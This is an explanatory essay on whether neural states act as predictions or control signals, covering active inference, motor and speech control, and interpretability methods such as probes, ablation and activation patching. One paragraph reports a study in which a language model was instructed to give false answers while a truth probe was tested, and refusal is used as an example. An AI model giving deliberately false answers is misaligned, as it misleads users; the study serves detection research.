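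This example gives the reflex a fixed strength. In the full equations, sensory precision also multiplies the error that drives the movement. An error of 18 with a weight of 1 produces the same push as an error of 2 with a weight of 9, so giving the sensors less weight would not make the arm move faster. Adams and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem by using two copies of the error. One in the spinal cord moves the muscle, and one in the thalamus, a relay on the way to the cortex, updates perception. Each has its own gain, so the brain could discount the evidence that the arm is still at 10 degrees while keeping the reflex strong.

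Under active inference, the brain has to reduce the weight it gives to some sensations during every voluntary movement. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) gives the example of raising a leg. The brain predicts that the leg is up, but sensation indicates that it is still down. Unless the brain briefly gives that sensation less weight, it will revise the prediction and the leg will stay down. Critics doubt that this weighting, called precision, can determine both what the brain believes and when the body moves.

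### The handshake robot

The same weighting applies to a robot that shakes hands. The robot has a prior about how a handshake goes, and a single parameter sets how far it revises this prior when the other person's hand moves differently. If it hardly revises the prior, its handshake is firm and forceful, but if it revises the prior completely, its grip is weak and its arm follows the person's movements.

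Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, measured this effect with a humanoid robot. They trained a neural network on four repeating arm movements and on the probabilities of switching between them. The network predicted the next joint angles, and the robot's motors moved the joints toward those angles. An experimenter then held both of the robot's arms and tried to push it from one movement into another.

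A parameter called the meta-prior controlled how heavily the network penalised departures of its current estimate from its prior. The researchers tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the experimenter needed more force at higher values. Above 0.1 the robot resisted so strongly that the experimenter ended up following it, while below 0.01 its movements became noisy. With the meta-prior at 0.01, the experimenter needed less force for switches that had occurred in the robot's training than for new ones, and 6 of 30 attempts at new switches failed.

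So one parameter can shift a working machine between leading and following. The experiment is not evidence that brains work this way, since the researchers themselves connected the predictions to the motors. During training, the network's output was only a prediction, adjusted to fit example movements. When the same output went to the motors, it also became a target for the arms. The network kept revising it to fit the sensed angles while the motors moved the arms toward it.

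### Predictions as set points

In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025) restate the theory in terms of feedback control. They describe reflexes as feedback loops whose set points are the predictions coming down from the brain, and they treat the equivalence of the preferred state and the predicted state as central to active inference. They use "prediction" to mean whatever the generative model implies the senses should be registering, which can be about the present as well as the future.

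A set point is a control signal, and Adams and colleagues had already described the movement specified by the motor cortex as "relatively resistant to change". If something knocks the arm off course, they expect the motor system to keep the same end point and send new predictions for the positions leading to it. Supporters of active inference and of the function view can therefore agree on how the signal behaves, and to that extent they disagree only about what to call it.

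The behaviour of the reflex won't settle the remaining disagreement. In the equilibrium point hypothesis, an older theory of movement, the brain also adjusts reflexes instead of calculating muscle commands. The descending signal sets the muscle length at which the reflex starts to act, but it doesn't predict anything. Parr and colleagues show that their equations reduce to this theory under certain assumptions, and to perceptual control theory, the tradition in which Marken works, under others.

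Medical evidence is similarly ambiguous. After a stroke damages the descending pathway, reflexes often become too brisk. Parr and colleagues infer that the pathway normally turns down the reflexes' gain, which in their theory is a precision. Supporters of the equilibrium point hypothesis attribute the same symptom to a fall in the threshold length.

Active inference adds the claim that the set point comes from the generative model that the brain also uses for perception. Adams and colleagues describe a simulation of handwriting in which an agent has the prior belief that an invisible moving target will pull its finger along. The internal pattern that made the agent write also let it recognise the same movement in another agent. If brains reuse patterns in this way, the same state can be a control signal when a person writes and a prediction when the person watches someone else write. A probe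 could read the same letter from that state in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether the spinal reflexes were receiving the signal.

### Goals as prior expectations

Reflexes can explain how a person reaches for a cup of coffee, but not why they want it. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015) identifies the central idea of active inference as expressing values as probability distributions. The model gives a high prior probability to the outcomes that the agent should seek, so their absence counts as a prediction error. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) gives the example of a person who predicts that they are drinking their morning coffee when they aren't, and who removes the error by making some.

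The philosopher Colin Klein asked why a hungry creature wouldn't simply stop predicting that it will eat, since that would also remove the prediction error until the creature starved. The usual reply is that some predictions, which researchers call first priors, are protected from revision. For example, human body temperature has to stay between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C. The prior for that range, which may be innate, has such high precision that a deviation leads to shivering or a search for shade rather than a new estimate of normal temperature.

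More flexible behaviour requires planning, which Krupnik contrasts with "merely reflexive" active inference. In a bacterium, chemical receptors act directly on the molecular motor, so the bacterium can't delay its response. A honeybee, however, can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying to the food. An animal that can wait like this can compare the likely results of different plans.

Planning models score each plan by its expected free energy, which is the sum of two terms, risk and ambiguity. Ambiguity measures how unclear the resulting observations would be. Risk measures how far the outcomes expected under the plan diverge from the preferred outcomes. For two possible outcomes, with expected probabilities q₁ and q₂ and preferred probabilities c₁ and c₂,

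risk = q₁ ln(q₁/c₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/c₂)

Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 90% to having coffee and 10% to having none. It predicts an 80% chance of getting coffee if it goes to the kitchen and a 10% chance if it stays at its desk. The risk is 0.04 for the kitchen and 1.76 for the desk. In these models, the logarithm of a plan's probability falls in proportion to its expected free energy. If ambiguity is the same for both plans and the constant of proportionality is 1, the agent goes to the kitchen about 85% of the time.

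Now the agent learns that the coffee machine is broken. Its expectation of getting coffee in the kitchen falls to 10%, so the two plans become equally bad, but its preference for coffee stays at 90%. If the preference had also fallen to 10%, the risk would have dropped to zero and the agent would have been content at its desk without coffee.

The distinction between predictions and control signals therefore reappears within the theory. Both distributions consist of probabilities, but evidence about the coffee machine changes only one, and the agent acts to make outcomes match the other. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, the philosopher Andy Clark thinks that a single construct, prediction, can replace beliefs, desires and rewards. They also quote Ryan Smith and colleagues, who developed planning models of this kind, as saying that the models' Bayesian beliefs "play the same functional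 role as representations of desired outcomes". On the function view, a state with that role is a control signal, whatever its mathematical form.

The separation disappears at the level of reflexes. Once the agent has chosen a plan, the brain still has to turn it into predicted sensations for the reflexes to fulfil, and there one signal again represents both the expected and the wanted position. Preferences can also change. Kiverstein and colleagues count habits and skills among the first priors, and a person can give up a habit such as drinking coffee. A preference may survive one disappointment and still change over several years.

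### Desire as a kind of prediction

Kiverstein and colleagues doubt that the size of an error can explain motivation. Smith and colleagues had compared three agents who want ice cream strongly, weakly or not at all, and attributed the difference to the size of the gap between having no ice cream now and the outcome each agent prefers. But an agent could register a large gap and do nothing about it. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that the explanation also needs affect, meaning an organism's concern for its own existence, felt as things going well or badly. Affect helps to set precision, so the organism acts on the errors that matter to it.

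Affect could explain which expectations the brain protects from revision, but a protected expectation still differs from an ordinary one. If affect gives my expectation of coffee so much weight that I make coffee instead of revising the expectation, then affect has turned that expectation into a control signal.

Krupnik goes further and defines desire itself as a belief about affect. At the top of his hierarchy is "raw desire", a conscious expectation of feeling better, and more specific desires and plans lie below it. A desire for a sweet, for example, is ultimately an expectation of feeling better. Habits can bypass this level, which is why people do many things without any noticeable desire to do them. Krupnik suggests that a set of brain regions called the default mode network supports raw desire, but he acknowledges knowing of no data showing that its activity comes before a specific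 desire and the dopamine release that accompanies it.

One of Krupnik's examples shows the difficulty of treating a single state as both a prediction and a desire. A hungry person opens the fridge, finds it empty and decides to wait until lunch. In Krupnik's account, the person can reduce the error in the meantime by revising the raw desire so that it predicts feeling worse for a while. He accepts that this amounts to desiring to feel worse. A more natural description is that the empty fridge leads the person to expect to feel worse until lunch, but the person still wants to feel better.

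## The view that predictions and control signals must be separate states

The person at the empty fridge expects to feel worse until lunch but wants to feel better. Yon and colleagues argue that explaining behaviour takes two kinds of state, one that tracks what is probable and one that tracks what is valuable. Their main example is a hand reaching for a mug. Before the reach, the brain has to register that the hand is by the person's side in order to plan the movement. It also has to specify the hand's position on the mug, and one state can't represent both positions at once.

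People who hold that the states must be separate are arguing against what supporters of active inference call a "desert landscape", in which predictions replace goals, drives and rewards. On that view, a hungry rat predicts that its hunger will end. It therefore predicts that it will press a lever for food, and this prediction makes it press. In older theories of learning, the rat believes that pressing brings food and, separately, assigns a value to food. These theories easily explain why a rat that has eaten its fill stops pressing. Food has lost its value for the moment, but the rat still knows what the lever does.

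### The zero-sum objection

Supporters of active inference answer that the same state can serve as either a prediction or a control signal, depending on its precision. Yon and colleagues reply that precision is zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less weight to the evidence against it. A prediction weighted heavily enough to move the arm therefore can't also be sensitive to where the arm is.

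The elbow from the last section shows how tight this connection is. If w is the prior's share of the total precision, the estimate x combines the prior m and the sensed angle s as

x = wm + (1 − w)s

Doubling both precisions changes nothing, since only the shares matter, and whatever the prior gains the senses lose. The reflex moves the arm in proportion to the gap between the estimate and the sensed angle, which is

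x − s = w(m − s)

If the sensors are accurate, this gap is also the error in the brain's estimate of the arm's angle. In this simple scheme, the arm can therefore move only as far as the estimate is wrong. With the prior at 30 degrees and the sensed angle at 10, a w of 0.9 gave the reflex an error of 18 degrees, and the estimate was wrong by the same amount. Reversing the weights made the estimate more accurate but left the reflex an error of only 2 degrees.

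Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, reports a blunter version of this argument from Wolfgang Schwartz. In most versions of predictive coding, a person perceives the content of the brain's best current hypothesis. Taken literally, this would mean that people act by hallucinating that they have already reached their goal, which Klein calls absurd.

The equations can avoid this problem because Adams and colleagues gave the reflex its own gain, separate from the one that governs perception. Suppose w is only 0.01 and the reflex multiplies its error by 100. The estimate is then 10.2 degrees, which is almost exactly right, and the reflex gets a push of 20, although it also multiplies any noise in the estimate by 100. But the brain now stores both 30 and 10.2, and only the second number changes as the arm moves. The two numbers function as a goal and a belief, so the objection succeeds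 against a theory with a single state but not against every theory that uses these equations.

### What makes a prediction motivate

Klein's own objection is about motivation and starts from the "dark room problem". An animal that wanted only to avoid prediction error could find a dark, quiet room and stay there, where nothing would surprise it. The usual answer is that the animal has protected priors about food and warmth, which the room would violate. Klein argues that the proposals for building such priors into predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He allows that the free energy principle might avoid this objection, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real animals.

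Two years later, in a short note, Klein (2020, *Predictive Processing*) added a worry about speed. Under the theory, the brain sends only errors up the hierarchy and has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal carries a single bit, the brain has to keep guessing until it reaches the elephant, like a parent offering a fussy toddler one snack after another and hearing only "no". An animal with a lion approaching may not have time for that many guesses. If the error is as detailed as the scene, it can specify the elephant by itself, and the brain could have sent the scene directly without the prediction.

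This argument counts against error signals as a general method more than against predictions as motives. Klein grants that extra traffic may be worth accepting locally for a fast answer, for example in controlling movement.

*Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) defends active inference against the worry that its mathematics has no term for desires. The paper distinguishes the older predictive coding models from later models of decision-making. According to the summary in *Active inference and speech motor control*, an error between the expected state and the current one updates perception in the later models, even during a movement. A different error, at a higher level, compares the outcome a person expects from an action with the outcome they desire, and drives the intention to act.

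That is close to what the critics had asked for. In 2020, Yon and colleagues suggested that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions could restore the distinction, and said they would welcome this. They also accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, provided that others do. In their view, error minimisation would then no longer unify everything, because animals that predict the future would differ in kind from viruses, which also minimise error in some sense.

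### Commands, copies and forward models

The main rival theories of movement keep the goal, the command and the prediction apart. State feedback control, which Houde and Nagarajan proposed for speech, is a good example. Applied to the elbow, with invented numbers, it works roughly like this:

1. The brain sets a desired state, with the elbow at 30 degrees.
2. It compares this with its estimate of the current state, which is 10 degrees, and finds a gap of 20.
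3. An inverse model turns the gap into a motor command, which goes to the muscles.
4. A copy of the command, called an efference copy, goes to a forward model. This works out what the command should do, and predicts that the elbow will be at 20 degrees a moment later.
5. The person is holding a heavy bag, so the sensors indicate only 16 degrees. The prediction is 4 degrees too high. If the brain trusts the prediction and the sensors equally, it settles on an estimate of 18.
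6. The gap between this estimate and the desired state is 12 degrees, and the brain issues its next command to close it.

The error of 4 degrees revises the estimate, while the gap of 12 degrees moves the arm. The desired state stays at 30 throughout.

An efference copy comes before the movement and matches it closely, so a probe could read the coming movement from it, but the copy doesn't move the arm. The command causes both the copy and the movement, just as the boiler in the first section warmed the room and set the forecaster's number. Blocking the nerve to the muscle would keep the arm still without changing the copy. If the copy were blocked instead, the arm would still start moving, but the brain would have to wait for sensory feedback before correcting the movement.

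Suppose an experimenter could raise the forward model's prediction from 20 degrees to 30 before any feedback arrived. The gap between the prediction and the goal would vanish, the commands would stop, and the arm would halt short of its goal. The prediction therefore influences the movement, but raising it makes the arm bend less, just as warming a thermostat's sensor by hand makes the room cooler. Raising the set point would make the arm bend more. To tell a prediction from a set point in a controller like this, a researcher has to check which way the movement changes, as well as whether it changes.

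Active inference does not need an efference copy, because its motor commands are already sensory predictions. Its supporters also count the absence of a difficult inverse model as an advantage. This advantage is smaller for speech, because a speaker who intends a certain vowel still has to map the sound to a position of the tongue and jaw. Bradshaw, Press and Davis acknowledge in their 2026 review of speech that learning this mapping will be an important challenge for the theory.

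### Disturbing a movement while it happens

Yon and colleagues cite reaching movements as evidence that people monitor their actions as they perform them. When something unexpectedly disturbs a visually guided reach, people correct it mid-movement.

A single state could also produce the correction. In the elbow example, with w at 0.9, the estimate is 29 degrees when the elbow has reached 20, so the reflex gets an error of 9. If someone then knocks the arm back to 15, the error rises to 13.5 and the reflex correctly pushes harder. But the estimate falls by only half a degree, to 28.5, so the person should hardly notice a knock of five degrees. People can in fact correct a movement while accurately perceiving what has gone wrong with it, which is the evidence against a single state. State feedback control explains this easily, as would the later active inference models, which also keep two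 errors.

Speech allows a more detailed test. In a typical experiment, people read single words aloud while headphones play their voice back with a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. Software raises the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, so that "head" sounds more like "had". Speakers unconsciously lower the formant in response. If the shift comes on random trials, this response, called compensation, starts within a few hundred milliseconds and stops when the shift stops. If the shift continues from trial to trial, the response builds up over tens of trials and persists for a while after the playback returns to normal, which is called adaptation.

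Active inference and its two main rival models can all explain these basic results. The DIVA model compares the sound directly with a stored target. It corrects the ongoing movement and, if the errors are consistent, also adds the corrections to its preplanned commands. State feedback control uses errors to revise its estimate of where the tongue and jaw are, and an extended version called FACTS learns a new mapping when errors persist. Bradshaw and colleagues propose that compensation and adaptation are the same process. In their account, the brain revises its expectation of how a given tongue position will sound, and revises it further when consistent errors make its hearing seem reliable.

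Some more detailed results favour their account. Hantzsch and colleagues combined several studies of random shifts, with more than 90 participants, and found that corrections carried over from an altered trial to a normal trial right after it. DIVA and FACTS seem to learn only from consistent errors, though letting them learn a little from every error might fix this. Niziolek and Guenther found that people corrected for shifts both within a vowel and across the boundary between two vowels, but corrected more for the latter even when the shifts were equal in size. DIVA predicts no correction within the target region, and state feedback control predicts equal corrections in both cases. A target represented as a probability distribution fits the pattern better, but other Bayesian models also have this feature.

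Active inference also covers the tendency of people in conversation to speak more like each other, which the two rival models do not cover. In experiments where pairs spoke in unison, Bradshaw and colleagues altered both voices so that copying the partner and correcting one's own voice required either the same change or opposite changes. Speakers adapted less when the changes were opposite. This suggests that listening to others and controlling one's own voice use the same predictions.

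The explanation of adaptation depends on two predictions that behave differently, so these results are less awkward for the critics than they look. Suppose a speaker aims for a first formant of 600 hertz and the headphones add 100. The tongue position that used to give 600 now sounds like 700, and the speaker's expectation for that position rises to perhaps 650. The intended sound stays at 600. To get it, the speaker moves to a position that used to give 550 and now hears 650, which is closer to the target. If the target had also risen to 650, the old position would have seemed right and the speaker would have changed nothing. The 2026 review, which shares an author, Clare Press, with the 2020 critique, says that the revised prediction acts as a belief, while the one corresponding to the goal stays unchanged.

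The speech evidence supports a shared model for hearing and speaking, but the model still has to keep what the speaker intends separate from what the speaker expects to hear.

It is harder to test whether speech commands are predictions of muscle sensation. Muscles can respond within 20 milliseconds when something disturbs the jaw, compared with 100 to 150 milliseconds for a change in the sound of the voice, so feedback from the muscles might be fast enough to guide speech. Researchers have tried to remove this feedback by numbing people's mouths, and found anything from negligible to significant effects on their speech. But one type of nerve block may fail in 20–25% of cases, and the numbing methods probably dull touch more than the sense of position.

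### Wanting without expecting pleasure

Yon and colleagues cite research by Robinson and Berridge in which people with addictions may expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. The expectation of pleasure and the urge to consume seem to depend on separate mechanisms. Similarly, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to perform actions that they believe will have no effect.

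This is a serious problem for Krupnik's proposal that desire is an expectation of feeling better. It is less of a problem for active inference in general, because taking the drug and enjoying it are different events. A person could predict with great confidence that they will take the drug and also predict, correctly, that they won't enjoy it. A stronger test would use a single event that a person wants but doesn't expect. For example, someone in a locked ward may crave a drug while being certain that they won't get it today. A theory needs separate states for the craving and the expectation to describe this, and the planning models of active inference have both.

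### Control without prediction

Perceptual control theory separates control from prediction in another way. Its supporters hold that much behaviour that seems to require a forecast is only feedback control, in which an animal keeps some perception at a set point. They often cite a fielder catching a high ball.

It seems that the fielder must predict where the ball will land. There is a simpler method. Ignoring air resistance, suppose the ball travels horizontally at u metres per second and stays up for T seconds. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is u(T − t). For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle at which they look up is the height divided by the distance:

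tangent = gt / 2u

Ignoring air resistance, the tangent of a ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate for a fielder standing where the ball will land. If the ball's horizontal speed is 20 metres per second, its flight lasts 4 seconds and g is rounded to 10, the tangent is 0.25 after one second, 0.50 after two and 0.75 after three. For someone standing 20 metres too far back, the rise slows down, with values of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.38. For someone 10 metres too close, it speeds up, with values of 0.30, 0.67 and 1.50. A fielder can therefore end up near the right place by running forward when the rise slows and back when it speeds up, without working out where the ball will land.

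A probe might still decode the landing point from the fielder's brain, since the running depends on it. Hiding the ball for a second would better test whether the fielder predicts that point. A fielder with a forecast could keep running to the predicted spot, whereas one using only feedback would have no view of the ball to steer by.

Feedback control acts only after something has gone wrong. Klein quotes the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby, who called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". In fast speech, a vowel may be nearly over before a correction based on its sound can begin. State feedback control deals with this delay by predicting, but DIVA relies mostly on preplanned commands, which don't involve a forecast. So fast, accurate movement isn't enough to show that a brain is predicting.

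### The same dispute among alignment researchers

*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023) makes a similar case from within AI safety research. Steven Byrnes accepts that the cortex predicts sensory input and learns from its errors, but he objects to describing the whole brain, including circuits that regulate the heart, as one prediction machine.

Byrnes illustrates this with a quiz about thermostats. One question involves two thermostats that control the same heater, which runs only if both call for heat. If one is set to 19 degrees and the other to 21, anyone who thinks of these settings as set points can see that the room will stay near 19. If the settings are predictions, however, the one set to 21 is wrong all winter, and nothing revises it. He reserves the word "prediction" for a signal "optimized to approximate a different signal that will occur in the future",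 such as the output of a weather-forecasting computer.

Byrnes also argues that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for learning to predict and learning to act. If a person expects a ball to bounce and it doesn't, they see what they should have expected. If they lose a game of chess, they learn that it went badly, but not which moves they should have made. Learning to predict can therefore use the error directly, while learning to act needs reinforcement learning or something like it.

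Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that control theory suits machines that engineers design, but is a very incomplete guide to brains and trained networks, which grow. He adds that active inference includes a standard form of reinforcement learning as a special case. He also complains that Byrnes never defines explicit prediction, although the phrase about approximating a future signal is a fair start. Leventov concedes that the algorithms in brains and machines almost always implement perception and action selection separately, but he argues that it is still useful to model the two together because each constantly affects the other.

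This leaves little disagreement about the parts themselves. Byrnes's argument from learning is strong for skills such as chess but weaker for reflexes, because the spinal cord already connects each sensor to the right muscle and doesn't have to learn which way to push. Two learning algorithms can also shape the same signal, as when an actor and a critic share their early layers. In 2024 Byrnes added an objection he considers obvious, that people can want something without expecting it, and vice versa. Leventov's earlier reply defined goals as beliefs about the future, which is consistent with Byrnes's point only if "belief" covers preferences as well as expectations.

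Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, thinks that prediction and planning are different kinds of work even if the brain sometimes uses the same machinery for both. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, describes getting out of bed by putting an image of himself getting up where his mind stores its next action. A few seconds later, his body carries it out. Although the image feels like an expectation and partly reflects what he has done on past mornings, he treats it as a plan because "its actual cognitive role is as a controller". He insists that he isn't persuading himself that he is likely to get up.

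Yudkowsky explains the resemblance as an accident of evolution, in which the brain reused the output of some predictive machinery to control action. He sees no deep law behind it, and cites the chess computer Deep Blue as a system that worked well while keeping prediction and planning separate. His evidence about his own brain is introspective, so it can't establish which circuits are involved. But his position is coherent, and it separates the claim that predicting and controlling are different functions from the claim that different parts of a system must perform them. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also divides the work of intelligence into two parts, while allowing that many kinds of machinery could do it.

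Deep Blue isn't quite as clean an example of this separation as Yudkowsky suggests. To judge a move, a chess program has to predict both its opponent's replies and its own later moves. The resulting line of play is both a forecast of what the program will do and the best plan it has found so far. If the opponent plays something else, the program searches again and may drop the whole line, but it still tries to win.

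## The view that only intervention can tell

A programmer can read a chess program's code to find out whether a stored move is a forecast or a plan. Nobody writes the algorithm inside a trained network, so interpretability researchers have adopted an experimental standard instead. By this standard, a signal drives an event only if changing the signal changes the event.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain what different kinds of evidence support, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the activations cause it, because both may have a common cause earlier in the network. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that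 they affect refusal on the prompts tested. But other mechanisms may also contribute to refusal, and the edit may fail against a new kind of attack.

### Why a probe can read what a network never uses

To train a linear probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations h at one layer and label each input with the property of interest, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to a constant b, giving a score w·h + b. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, but not the network, until plural subjects get high scores and singular ones don't. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

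Suppose the layer has only two activations, and for one sentence they are 5 and 1. A probe with weights of 1 and 1 computes their sum, 6, but the next layer might use only their difference, 4. The sum could then predict plural subjects very well without affecting anything the network does, because the probe's training doesn't depend on what the next layer uses.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several ways this can happen. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing. A probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A flexible probe with hidden layers may compute the property itself. Given the positions of chess pieces, for example, it could learn to recognise checkmate even if the network never computed that.

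In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect probes that learn a task themselves instead of reading the answer from the network. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that recovers them must have memorised them. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) gives Hewitt and Liang's definition of a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points.

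High selectivity still doesn't show that the network uses the property. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can accurately decode properties that a model doesn't need for its task. In the same year Elazar and colleagues tested use directly with amnesic probing, which deletes the property from the activations and measures how the network's behaviour changes. For a single probe direction w, the edited activations are

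h′ = h − ((h·w) / (w·w)) w

In the example with two activations, this turns (5, 1) into (2, −2). The sum is now 0, so the probe can no longer read the property, but the difference is still 4, so the network behaves as before. If the next layer had used the first activation alone, its input would have dropped from 5 to 2. Real properties are often spread over many directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on the property.

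Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what the output depends on. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to give false answers about factual statements, and used a probe that detects truth. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of simpler features. They ranked these features by how strongly the probe reads them, and separately by how much they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

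Deleting 54 shared features flipped the model's answer on 27% of statements, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe read and 1% for random ones. Some gap is unsurprising, since the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output. The gap was smaller, 12% against 8.5%, when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

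*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds a control for models that reason in writing before they answer. A probe that seems to read the final answer early may only be detecting that the model is about to mention that answer in passing, so researchers should also test for the upcoming mention at the same point in the text. If a probe fails to train, that isn't evidence that the information is absent.

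### Futures that a model did not choose

It is especially hard to interpret a probe that looks for alternatives a model has rejected, because these never appear in its output. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims about them. The activations may contain information about a possible future (content). The model may construct or update that information while deciding (computation). And the information may help to determine what the model does (guidance). Sion proposes four experimental contrasts:

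1. To test for content, change the unchosen future while keeping the choice fixed, and check whether the signal follows.
2. To rule out shortcuts, compare the probe with simpler ways of getting the same answer from the prompt, the choice or the list of candidates.
3. To test for computation, vary how much search the task requires and look for matching changes in the model's internal processing.
4. To test for guidance, alter the represented future and check whether the choice changes as predicted.

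Sion's experiments cover content and shortcuts. The language model Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small imaginary world, in which actions A and B each started a separate path through states with arbitrary names. It had to answer with the letter of the better path. A probe had to use the activations just before the answer to pick out the second state on the rejected path from six candidates. The worlds came in pairs with the same best action but different rejected paths, and the probe had to be right in both. Guessing would get both right about one time in 36, or 0.028.

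Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and ran the final test once, on 293 new pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195. The probe had to beat four baselines to meet the criterion, and it beat one.

This failure is weak evidence about the model. The probe compared the activations with fixed representations of the states' names, and follow-up tests showed that it couldn't reliably identify even states printed in the prompt. When Sion instead represented each candidate by the model's activations when processing its name, the score rose to 0.688. But only two states lay at the second step, one on each path, so a decoder that could identify the chosen one could find the other by elimination. A decoder that did this scored 0.818, so the rise to 0.688 was no evidence that the model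 represented the rejected path separately.

Sion's last design blocked this shortcut. The rejected path forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the branches swapped roles between paired worlds. The model's choice stayed the same, and the activations that represented the two candidates were bit-for-bit identical. A decoder given only those activations must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. (Sion scored each world separately here. A decoder that gives opposite answers in paired worlds by chance can get both right in half of the pairs without any information.) The probe reached 0.521 across 141 families of related worlds, and chance would produce a result that good about 18% of the time.

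This time the probe had passed tests of its sensitivity. It picked out a state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, and the continuation of the chosen path with an accuracy of 0.756. It also found the rejected continuation with an accuracy of 0.703 when the rules that differed came before the candidates' names, which allowed the activations on those names to differ too. Some information about the rejected path could be decoded, but perhaps only with the help of those activations. All these later results are exploratory. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed, and did not run it. Even a clear success would have shown only what information the signal contained, because none of these experiments altered the signal to see whether the choice changed.

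### Deleting, replacing and adding signals

Ablation deletes a signal, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. If this reduces a model's accuracy on a task from 80% to 20%, the signal's necessity score, as Barez and colleagues define it, is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. The model's performance on that task depends on the signal, but the score doesn't show what the signal represents. Cutting the wire from a thermostat's thermometer would also disrupt the heating. Barez and colleagues recommend deleting random components of the same size for comparison and checking the effect on unrelated tasks.

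Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Suppose a model continues "The keys" with "are" and "The key" with "is". Its preference, the score for "are" minus the score for "is", is 3 on the plural prompt and −2 on the singular one. Copying one activation from the plural run into the singular run raises the preference there to 2. The patch has recovered

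(2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8

of the difference between the runs. That activation therefore carries information that later parts of the model can use to tell the two cases apart. This is more informative than ablation, since mere damage would rarely produce the right alternative answer.

A failed patch is much weaker evidence. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model that moved through a small grid toward a goal. They moved the goal or the agent so that a different action became best, and copied activations between the two versions. Patching any one of three layers never changed the action in 456 runs, but patching all the layers at once always did. The action stayed the same, as it should have, in 144 control runs. The model clearly used the positions, but a researcher who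 had tried only single layers might have concluded that it didn't.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, often one that a probe has found. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that guides a simulated mouse through mazes, often to a piece of cheese. They found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that track the cheese's location, and could redirect the mouse by changing a single activation. Successful steering shows that a signal can change behaviour, but not that the network normally produces the behaviour that way, since the edit may be stronger than anything that occurs naturally.

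Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the network's whole algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and stores the subtotal in a certain set of activations. The researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, and copies those activations from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. A high score is strong evidence that the network uses those activations as the subtotal, because the output has to change to one particular value.

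Researchers often don't know which activations hold a variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search, which learns a mapping from activations to variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that a flexible enough mapping can match even an untrained network to almost any algorithm, so a high score is weak evidence unless the mapping is simple.

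Causal abstraction can separate predictions from control signals if the researcher builds the difference into the hypothesis. For a thermostat, the hypothesis would have separate variables for the set point and the temperature reading, with opposite effects on the heating.

### When an edit misleads

An edit can create activations that the network never produces on its own. Suppose the normal activations for some class of inputs, plotted as pairs of numbers, fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, for nearly any shape, some swaps land outside it, and they measured similar departures from normal activations in three common methods.

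An edit that moves activations away from their natural values may be harmless if it has no effect on later layers. But it could activate a pathway that is normally inactive. The output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, even though the network normally uses a different mechanism. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising edits that move too far from natural activations, but they present this only as an initial step.

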